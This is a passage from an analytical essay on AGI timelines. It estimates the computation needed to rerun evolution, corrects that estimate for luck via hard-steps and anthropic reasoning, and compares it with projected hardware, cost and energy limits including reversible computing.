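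The last row of the table comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post that takes the objection to its extreme. Natural selection acts on DNA, and an animal's survival depends on its heart, gut and surroundings as much as on its brain, so the post proposes simulating everything down to the molecules rather than only neural activity. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, these inputs give 10^60 FLOP. The post reports 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, neither of which follows from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected total and call the published one a probable typo.

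Even 10^60 would be far too low for an actual molecular simulation. The figure allows one FLOP per atom per second, but such simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Ahuja and Schmidt add that the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms because the atoms affect one another. As an estimate of what intelligence requires, though, the figure is surely much too high, since nearly all of those atoms could move differently without changing any animal's intelligence. The post does show that "the computation done by evolution" has no natural boundary, and that an attempt to copy everything would never be complete.

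### Whether a simple world would do

One reply to Sempere is that a rerun of evolution might resemble an enormous number of fairly simple games more than a simulated planet. Cotra's own report makes the related point that programs that play video games take roughly as much computation as the games do, and she expected the player to keep needing more computation than the game as players improve. Where several intelligent creatures have to interact, each can be a copy of the same program. In Go, for example, the rules take almost no computation and all the difficulty comes from the opponent. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and the next version used no human games. If other animals were the most demanding part of our ancestors' environment, the neuron count already includes much of the computation needed to simulate that environment.

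But a program that beats everyone at Go can only play Go. The game is evidently too simple an environment to produce general intelligence, however good the opponents are.

Shulman and Bostrom also think that an artificial environment would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nature rewards quick instincts and sharp eyesight as well as reasoning, but engineers could design an environment that specifically rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. Engineers could also test a candidate without simulating its brain for a full natural lifespan, so a good test might take less computation than the estimate based on neuron counts suggests. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, AI programs already learned in very abstract environments, such as collections of theorems to prove and tournaments of simple games.

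Giving the creatures robot bodies in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but Shulman and Bostrom reject this as far too slow. Physics limits how fast robots can operate, so repeating important stretches of evolution might take millions of years.

The answer depends on how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve in it, so people in this dispute could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the answer. Sempere proposed that somebody estimate the minimum detail needed, and then how much computation such a world would take. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to estimate the level of detail and about five trying to estimate how much computation existing simulations use, but gave up on both.

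Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only the detail that human senses can perceive, but microbes shaped our evolution and we can't see them. Simulating a small region would save computation, but the weather inside it depends on the weather outside, and a smaller region holds fewer animals and so fewer mutations. They could have skipped the long periods in which little changed if they had known which periods mattered for intelligence. They also realised that the exercise was losing its purpose. The evolution estimate is attractive because it rests on something that happened, but a minimal world is a guess about what might have been enough.

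Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere consulted, suggested a sensible scale for how much it matters to leave out the environment. If the environment adds 10% to the computation, the estimate is too imprecise for the addition to matter. If it takes as much computation as the neurons, leaving it out is a concern; at ten times as much it is a mistake, and at 10^10 times it is a disaster. The arguments for simple worlds are good enough to make the disaster unlikely, but nobody has evolved general intelligence in any simulated world. A reasonable low case is therefore no correction. For a high case, the eight orders of magnitude in the row with a Minecraft computer for every nematode seem generous.

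### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We can't infer from our own existence how lucky Earth was, since every civilisation finds that it evolved. This bias, called an observation selection effect, makes intelligence different from almost every other evolved trait. *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides by Shulman, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the fact that bats and dolphins have it is evidence that it isn't that hard. We could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, so the same inference about intelligence is suspect.

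There are two leading philosophical answers to how to correct for the bias. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers of your kind, your "reference class". Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Your room number is a hundred times more likely under heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. This answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains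 only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, seeing your room number gives you no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at one half.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is a hundred times more likely than heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. The number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is one half, whichever reference class you chose.

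SSA and SIA differ enormously when the question is about planets. Suppose you initially consider two hypotheses equally likely. On the easy hypothesis, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and on the hard one, only one in 10^1000 does. With SSA and a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, every observer comes from a successful planet under both hypotheses, so our existence doesn't favour either. With SIA, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers like us it predicts, which makes the easy one roughly 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one. Even if other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be far more likely under SIA.

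SIA doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet, and we see no signs of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly and everywhere, fewer observers would make either observation. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA leaves room for intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. So even someone who accepts SIA may need to correct the estimate, though only by a limited amount.

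Many people will find it objectionable that SIA can settle a question of biology with almost no biological evidence. SIA also has consequences that are harder to accept. For example, if you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. Philosophers have not settled whether to use SIA or SSA, so for an estimate of computation it seems safer to use SSA and see what the biological evidence can show without SIA.

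### Clever animals that are not our ancestors

Under SSA, the selection effect guarantees that an observer's own ancestors made every necessary step, but not that other lineages made the same ones. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for convergent evolution, in which an ability evolves separately in several lineages.

The octopus is the best example. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that our last common ancestor with it lived at least 560 million years ago. That ancestor, from which nematodes also descend, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have memory, use tools and communicate by sight, and they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out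 of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

These animals make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use. Shulman describes three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have these abilities. There may be a very hard step between crow-level and human-level intelligence. Or the wormlike ancestor may already have had, by great luck, a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

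The last possibility is hard to rule out because all these animals inherited their neurons from that ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. Such a shared inheritance can be misleading. Eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different, yet all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An octopus brain may also be a poor guide if its design can't be scaled up to human level, just as a chess program's methods are no use for most other tasks.

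If the final steps to human-level intelligence were easy, we might expect to find other species that have it. Their absence is weak evidence that the steps were hard, because the first species to reach that level tends to prevent others from doing so. Humans have taken over the niche of the tool-using animal, and every other hominid is extinct.

### Evidence from timing

When intelligence appeared is also informative. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through this period. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans would probably have arrived much earlier.

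The physicist Brandon Carter took this further, in an argument that Shulman and Bostrom retell. Nothing connects the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star, so before looking at any evidence we should allow the typical time to be anything from very short to absurdly long. Our late arrival rules out the very short times, and most of the remaining range is far longer than a few billion years. Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve than a planet usually has, and that we are an exception. The argument gives a reason to expect some correction for luck, but its strength depends on how wide a range we allow at the start, and it doesn't establish how rare intelligence is.

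In the model that Carter and the economist Robin Hanson used, a lucky step, or "hard step", is a change that takes longer on average than the whole habitable period, even when everything it needs is in place. Hanson illustrates the model with locks. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error, and on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each person who tries has one hour for all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one typical success, the times in order of length are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hardest locks take similar times because anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time. For the same reason, a lock that took a million years on average would take about as long as these three in a successful attempt.

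The time a step took therefore doesn't reveal how hard it was. But the time left over at the end is about as long as the gap between hard steps, so it does give a rough idea of how many there were. With 5.5 billion years in all and 1.1 billion left, five is a natural guess. More exactly, the completion times of the hard steps behave like points scattered at random over the habitable period. The chance that all n of them fall in the first four-fifths is 0.8^n:

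| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's 21% for seven steps and conclude that there were fewer than eight, but a 21% chance is too high to justify that conclusion. The calculation gives much stronger evidence against hundreds of hard steps, and so against the idea that evolution was improbably lucky at every stage. Even this depends on the assumption that life on Earth would have lasted until the Sun ended it. If some other disaster would have ended it within the next hundred million years, the leftover time is much shorter and there could easily have been dozens of hard steps.

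The model also doesn't account for evolutionary dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a thousand can evolve into a human brain, and the first design to appear takes over every niche. Success would then be rare, but the timing on successful planets would look ordinary.

### Turning luck into computation

If a fraction p of comparable runs succeeds, one success takes 1/p runs on average, and the expected computation rises by the same factor. If one run in a hundred succeeds, the estimate rises a hundredfold, from 10^41 to 10^43 FLOP. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3/p runs.

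For p, the success rate of a run, Ege Erdil used a model in which Hanson estimates how common expanding civilisations are from the absence of visible aliens. Ahuja and Schmidt, who summarise the argument, give Hanson's median as one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets. Using that rate as p would raise the estimate to 10^61 FLOP. This choice is pessimistic because many planets might produce intelligent beings who never expand.

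Erdil nevertheless concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. He based this on a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman of the evolutionary argument) that many separate runs are much less useful than one run that is many times longer. A long run keeps every step it completes, but if a planet in a set of separate runs completes five hard steps and runs out of time before the sixth, the next planet has to start again from the first.

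In the hard-step model, the chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to t^n, as Shulman and Bostrom note. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. To raise a chance of one in 10^20 to near even odds, the run has to be longer by a factor of about 10^(20/n). This is 3.3 orders of magnitude for six steps, Hanson's rough estimate. Across the range he considers plausible, it goes from 1.7 for twelve steps to 6.7 for three. An upper limit of about six orders of magnitude therefore covers every case in that range except three steps. If there was only one hard step, the run would have to be longer by the full 20 orders of magnitude. Extra time doesn't help with dead ends, so engineers would have to go back to the point where the bad design took over and try again.

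Erdil also argued that we may need no correction. In Hanson's model, the last hard step probably happened around 300 million years ago, while the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years. If six hard steps are scattered over 5.5 billion years, any given step has only about a 1% chance of having taken less than ten million years, so the ape-to-human transition is unlikely to have been a hard step.

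This is persuasive only if the transition needed something that apes had and earlier animals lacked. If the brains of early mammals were already good enough, a hundred million years or more may have passed before a lucky change happened to occur in an ape. The transition's recent date is therefore not evidence against a hard step unless the wait was also short. Shulman and Bostrom more cautiously infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, though even one would be enough to affect the estimate.

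### Steps that engineers can skip

Luck in evolution adds to the computing power engineers need only if it came in steps they have to repeat. The origin of life may have been extremely improbable, but engineers don't need to repeat it to run an evolutionary algorithm. Shulman makes the same point about multicellular life, which engineers can skip because they already have computers. Luck in the layout of the Solar System or in avoiding meteor impacts is similarly unlikely to matter.

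The case of neurons is less clear. Engineers have mathematical models that predict neurons' behaviour well, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that these models might lack something subtle and important. Even if evolving neurons took luck, animals still have them, so engineers can dissect and study their nervous systems, as Shulman observes. A hard step between apes and humans would be a bigger problem, because it might be what engineers are trying to find.

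Whether any hard steps remain after these omissions matters more than how many remain. Suppose evolution had n equally hard steps, and one planet in 10^20 completes them all. If each step takes T years on average, the chance of completing all of them in 5.5 billion years is approximately (5.5 billion ÷ T)^n ÷ n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Setting this equal to 10^-20 gives T. Converting T to seconds and multiplying by 10^25 FLOP/s, the rate for simulating Cotra's nematodes, gives the computation needed for one remaining step.

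| Hard steps in evolution | Average wait for each step | Cost if one step remains (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^16 years | 4 × 10^48 |
| 6 | 4 × 10^12 years | 10^45 |
| 12 | 5 × 10^10 years | 1.5 × 10^43 |

If there are six equally hard steps in all and none has to be repeated, the estimate stays at 10^41 FLOP. One remaining step raises it by four orders of magnitude. A second only doubles that, because the engineers can save the population after the first success and continue from there. If the steps are not equally hard, the estimate depends on which ones remain, and we can't tell that from the record of planets where evolution succeeded.

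The corrections for luck and for the environment multiply, because a longer run also has to simulate the environment for longer. With one hard step out of six remaining and a Minecraft computer for every 100 square metres, the total is about 1.25 × 10^45 FLOP. With a Minecraft computer for every worm instead, it is about 5 × 10^52 FLOP.

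## Projecting the supply of computing power and checking it against energy and money

The gap in computing power is the 10^41 FLOP that animals' nervous systems have performed minus the computation that people can buy. The hard part of projecting how much people can buy is choosing a growth rate, because people use "Moore's law" to mean at least four kinds of growth with very different rates.

### Four trends with one name

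Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area of chip, is the measure closest to what Moore described, and it now grows slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC plans to start making chips with its A14 process in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), these will be about 1.2 times as dense as chips made with TSMC's N2 process. If density still doubled every two years, that gain would take six months. The A13 process follows in 2029 and adds only 6%, which would take two months at that rate. On-chip memory had stopped shrinking in the processes before N2, as Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports, but N2 shrinks it again.

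Designers can make a chip faster without packing its transistors more densely. They can make it bigger, give more of its area to the operations that AI needs, or have it calculate with less precise numbers. Epoch AI compared 470 models of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that speed doubled every 2.3 years. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, has claimed a 25-fold gain every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years, which is much faster than the growth in the data for that period.

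Price-performance, which also depends on what the chips cost, doubled every 2.5 years for the same GPUs. For AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI finds that it grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so performing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's score.

Confusing speed with price-performance can badly distort a long projection. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the company's P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only 37-fold. The gap between the two measures is 0.7 orders of magnitude after nine years and would be nearly six after 70 years at the same rates.

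The computation used in the largest training runs, in which developers fit an AI model to its data, has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending, as the cost of these runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips gives 5.2, which is enough to explain the whole increase.

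| Trend | Rate | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, strict sense | doubles every 2 years | 6.6 |
| Speed per GPU, 2006–2021 | doubles every 2.3 years | 7.7 |
| Price-performance of GPUs, 2006–2021 | doubles every 2.5 years | 8.2 |
| Price-performance of AI chips since 2023 | 1.49x a year | 5.8 |
| Total computing power of new AI chips since 2024 | 2.5x a year | 2.5 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5x a year | 1.8 |
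| Computation in the largest training runs since 2020 | 5x a year | 1.4 |

Price-performance is the right trend for someone with a fixed budget, but its current growth rate of 49% a year is a poor guide to the rest of the century because it comes from three years of sales. Price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's newest generation. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which covers only the statistical error within those three years. In older studies collected by Epoch AI, estimates of the time needed for a tenfold gain range from 5 to 15 years.

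### The research that keeps the trend going

Improvements in chips have depended on a growing amount of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the wages of university graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. On this measure, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years.

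The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. It drops to 8 when counting only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors. For Intel alone it is about 350, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. At the central rate, 70 more years of steady growth would require about 110 times as many researchers as today.

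*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for this kind of study, objects that the data do not test whether extra researchers speed up progress. If they do, the survey accepts that ideas have become harder to find. If they add very little, most of the extra effort was wasted, and its growth is no sign that the problems got harder. The survey develops this criticism for the economy as a whole and says that it applies to the other cases too. Bloom and colleagues did repeat their analysis on the assumption that doubling the researchers less than doubles the ideas, and productivity still fell. But they used an exponent of three-quarters, which tests only a mild version of the objection.

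This leaves a wide range for a projection. Perhaps the industry could have managed with far fewer researchers, in which case the trend can continue without a hundredfold increase in their number. But nobody has seen chip density double every two years for decades with a constant number of researchers, so a forecaster who extends the trend 70 years ahead is also making an assumption about research budgets, stated or not.

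### How the 2012 projection turned out

Shulman and Bostrom compared the computing power needed to rerun evolution in one year with the fastest computer of 2012, Japan's K computer, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. The wait is therefore:

years = 6.7 × (orders of magnitude in the speed needed − 16)

The low end of their published range, 10^31 FLOP/s, is 15 orders of magnitude above the K computer, and Moore's law would take 100.5 years to reach it. Their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap therefore holds at the low end by about six months. With the corrected low end of 10^34 FLOP/s, the wait is 121 years. It is 141 years for their very simple neurons and 188 years for the most detailed ones.

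We can check the first 14 years of this projection. At 6.7 years per tenfold gain, the top machine of 2026 should run at about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the site performs about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is more than a thousand times the projected speed, and the 2012 trend would not have reached it until 2047.

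However, the K computer's rating is for 64-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers, which are much less precise but good enough for training AI. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, this difference accounts for a factor of 4. The factor may be larger, since *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) treats the work in a multiplication as proportional to the square of the number of bits, which would make it 16.

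The two machines also differ greatly in cost. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s and cost $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. At the same cost per chip, Colossus 2 would be worth about $46 billion. If we assume that the K computer cost around a billion dollars, the budget has grown by 1.7 orders of magnitude. The price-performance of GPUs accounts for another 1.9, using the 2006–2021 rate up to 2023 and 49% a year since then. The 5.2 orders of magnitude between the two machines then divide up roughly as follows:

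| Source of the gain, 2012–2026 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better price-performance of chips | 1.9 |
| Bigger budget | 1.7 |
| 16-bit numbers in place of 64-bit | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Remainder, probably from chips specialised for AI | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The rate Shulman and Bostrom used was a good forecast of growth in computing power per dollar. They expected 2.1 orders of magnitude in 14 years, and the actual gain was about 1.9. The rest of the growth in computing power came from sources they had considered separately. They wrote that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could add only a few more orders of magnitude, and these sources have now added about three.

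These extra gains are hard to repeat. Another 1.7 orders of magnitude in the budget would mean a data centre worth more than two trillion dollars. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers might give another 0.6 to 1.2 orders of magnitude, if simulated brains can tolerate the lower precision, but that would leave only a few bits to remove.

### The gap today

If Colossus 2 ran for a year on one job, it would perform:

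1.5 × 10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP

The shortfall from 10^41 is 12.3 orders of magnitude. Finishing the job in a year with today's chips would take two trillion data centres of this size. This assumes that every chip always runs at its top speed, which never happens in practice. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed, the shortfall would be 12.8 orders of magnitude. Using every AI chip in the world would reduce the shortfall by only about one order of magnitude, since manufacturers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared in late 2025.

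The date when the gap closes depends almost entirely on which trend one extends. The table starts from Colossus 2 in November 2026. One row extends the growth of the largest AI data centre, which Epoch AI found has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024. The last column shows how much spending would have to grow by the end of each projection if price-performance improves by 49% a year throughout.

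| Trend that continues | Years to close the gap | Date | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU price-performance, 2006–2021 rate | 101 | 2128 | none |
| AI chip price-performance, 49% a year | 71 | 2098 | none |
| Computing power of new AI chips, 2.5x a year | 31 | 2058 | 9 million times |
| Size of the largest data centre | 24 | 2051 | 160 million times |
| Computation in training runs, 5x a year | 18 | 2044 | 2 billion times |

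No one could afford the budgets in the last three rows. Two billion times $46 billion is about 10^20 dollars, while the world's annual economic output is roughly 10^14 dollars. If the cost of training keeps growing at the measured 3.5-fold a year, the multiple is closer to four billion. Extending the fivefold growth to 2044 therefore implicitly assumes a budget about a million times the size of the world economy.

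There are already signs that fivefold annual growth can't last that long. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but it doesn't expect Meta's Hyperion site, with the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, to be ready until January 2028. Hyperion would have 2.5 times the computing power of Colossus 2 and come 14 months later, while fivefold annual growth would mean a more than sixfold increase over that period. Developers can make training runs grow faster than data centres for a while, by using more of each site for longer or linking several sites, but those options eventually run out.

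A more sensible projection lets spending rise to some ceiling and then relies on improvements in price-performance. Suppose governments spent ten trillion dollars on the project, about a tenth of the world's annual output. That is 2.3 orders of magnitude more than the cost of Colossus 2. Price-performance would then have to improve by the remaining 10 orders of magnitude, which shortens the wait from 71 years to 58. Each tenfold increase in the budget saves only 5.8 years, because price-performance improves tenfold in that time.

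The same rule works for errors in the requirement. If the computation needed is 10^45 FLOP, for example because one hard step remains, the wait at current spending grows by four times 5.8 years, to about 94 years. If the requirement can be reduced to 10^35 FLOP, the wait is about 36 years. The growth rate matters as much. The wait for 10^41 FLOP is 56 years if price-performance grows 66% a year and 92 years if it grows 36% a year, the two ends of the confidence interval.

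### The price of 10^41 FLOP

We can also put the gap in dollars. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. If a chip lasts five years, the working life that Ho and colleagues assume, then a dollar buys:

9 × 10^10 FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

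At this price, the chips alone for 10^41 FLOP cost 7 × 10^21 dollars. Stargate Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings, cables and cooling, which would raise the total to about 2 × 10^22 dollars. Electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 2 × 10^21 dollars if the chips are as efficient as an H100. The total is roughly 200 million years of world economic output. Finishing the computation in one year would cost almost five times as much, because each chip would do only a fifth of the work it could do in its lifetime.

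Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing today, but it limits how far that cost can fall. In an example from Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If Nvidia had given the chip away, the computation would still have cost about a tenth as much. Cheaper manufacturing can therefore cut the total cost only about tenfold. After that, computing gets cheaper only if electricity does or if chips use less of it.

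Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price-performance. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For the price of 10^41 FLOP to fall by 12 orders of magnitude with electricity at its present price, efficiency would have to improve by about 11 orders of magnitude, which conventional chips can't achieve.

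### How efficient conventional chips can become

Real chips use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit at room temperature. Ho and colleagues estimated how much engineers could reduce this energy use without giving up CMOS, the technology in almost all of today's processors.

They first estimated the energy a transistor uses each time it switches. A transistor that worked at exactly the Landauer limit would make constant errors, so they allowed 10 to 100 times as much energy for reliability and settled on a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. They then estimated the number of switches in one operation. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of the transistors on a chip switch at any one time, so the minimum is about 30. The circuits that control the calculation on a real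 chip could raise the number to 3,000. Multiplying the two ranges gives the energy per operation, and inverting the result gives 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 operations per joule.

The wires between transistors may waste even more energy, because the chip has to charge them every time it sends a signal. The energy for this is:

capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Engineers have hardly reduced the capacitance in 15 years. They can shorten the wires by making the transistors smaller, and they can lower the voltage from about 0.7 volts to perhaps 0.1, below which ones and zeros become hard to distinguish. With these inputs, the wires alone would limit a chip to between 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 operations per joule. (The paper prints 1.3 × 10^18 for the upper end, a tenth of what its inputs give.) Current leaking through idle transistors was too small to matter.

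Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and combined them. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. For 16-bit numbers the limit is a sixteenth of that, about 3 × 10^14. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so efficiency could still improve about 200-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude.

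Newer hardware has achieved little of this gain. Colossus 2's computers draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and their efficiency works out to 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws slightly more power but has only a little over half the computing power. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain will take about 21 years.

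This is a serious problem for the 71-year projection. Cheaper chips can improve price-performance by about one order of magnitude and better efficiency by another 2.3, for a total of 3.3. At 49% a year, price-performance would improve that much in 19 years and then stop, nine orders of magnitude short of the projection. If the limit is too low by a factor of 10 or even 100, growth would last only another 6 to 12 years.

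### Years of world energy use

The energy needed for the computation is 10^41 FLOP divided by the number of operations per joule. People use roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year from all sources. The last row of the table uses Erdil's assumption that one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.

| Technology | Operations per joule | Energy needed (joules) | Years of world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^28 | 120 million |
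| Limit of conventional chips, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 570,000 |
| Limit of conventional chips, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 35,000 |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 | 50 to 500 |

The project is infeasible even allowing for the uncertainty in these limits. If chips turned out to be 25 times as efficient as Ho and colleagues' central estimate (two standard deviations better), the 4-bit version would still need all the world's energy for 1,400 years. Even if the chips were free, the electricity for the 16-bit version would cost about 10^19 dollars at today's prices, or 100,000 years of world output.

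Animals could perform a computation that humanity can't because their energy use was spread over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a rerun would have to fit it into a human timescale. At the efficiency of the human body, about 10^13 FLOP per joule, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^28 joules. Over the 600 million years since the first neurons, that is 17 exajoules a year, about 3% of what people now use. On this estimate, an H100 is about a seventh as efficient as a human body, which is not a huge difference.

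The supply of power also prevents the computation used in training runs from growing fivefold a year for long. If computation grows at that rate and efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the power needed grows almost fourfold a year. Starting from one data centre the size of Colossus 2, a run would need 30 gigawatts by the middle of 2029. Epoch AI (2025) compares that to 5% of the average load on the US grid, or 90% of the load on the UK's. By 2034, a run would need as much energy as all of humanity uses. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will draw about 2.3 gigawatts when complete in 2028.

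If Microsoft filled that site with the most efficient conventional chips that physics seems to allow, they would perform 2 × 10^31 16-bit operations or 3 × 10^32 4-bit operations in a year, still 8 to 10 orders of magnitude too few. With the world's entire energy supply, the same chips would perform 2 × 10^35 to 3 × 10^36 operations a year. We can take this as the most that conventional computers could do in a year on the energy people use now. Anyone who needs more operations would have to find new sources of energy, a different kind of computer or a less demanding method.

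### What reversible computing would change

The limits above apply to computers that throw information away. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two numbers and keeps only the answer can't recover the inputs, and by Landauer's principle, losing that information releases a minimum amount of heat. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could avoid this minimum. Its circuits would also use adiabatic switching, which recovers most of the electrical energy stored in each transistor and wire, while conventional circuits turn nearly all of it into heat. Ho and colleagues left adiabatic switching out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware, so their 200-fold limit doesn't apply to reversible machines.

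Rerunning evolution in a year would require this kind of computer or something equally unusual. If all the energy people use went to the job, there would be 6 × 10^-21 joules for each FLOP, enough to erase two bits at room temperature. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping one 16-bit result erases about 16 bits. With only 1% of the world's energy, there would be a fiftieth of the energy needed to erase one bit for each FLOP.

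Cooling an ordinary computer to a few degrees above absolute zero doesn't get around this on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy to pump out the heat as the computer saves. It could help in deep space, where the surroundings are already cold.

In the usual adiabatic designs for reversible computing, a circuit wastes less energy the more slowly it switches, and the waste per operation falls roughly in proportion to the speed. A chip that runs at a thousandth of the speed loses about a thousandth as much energy on each operation, but finishing on time then takes a thousand times as many chips. To do 10^41 FLOP in a year on 1% of the world's energy, engineers would have to reduce the energy per operation to nearly eight orders of magnitude below the 16-bit limit of conventional chips. If they did it only by slowing the chips down, they would need nearly eight orders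 of magnitude more chips than the 10^22 dollars' worth that the job already requires. Reversible computing could therefore remove the energy limit, but using it to rerun evolution would require chips that cost almost nothing to make.

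## Measuring how wasteful blind evolutionary search is

Conventional computers could not perform 10^41 FLOP in a year even with all the world's energy, so engineers would have to search much more efficiently than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could, because natural selection is wasteful in ways that are fairly easy to avoid. But they found no basis for measuring the waste, so they left open whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. For their argument to work, the saving may have to be as large as 30 orders of magnitude.

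### Where the waste comes from

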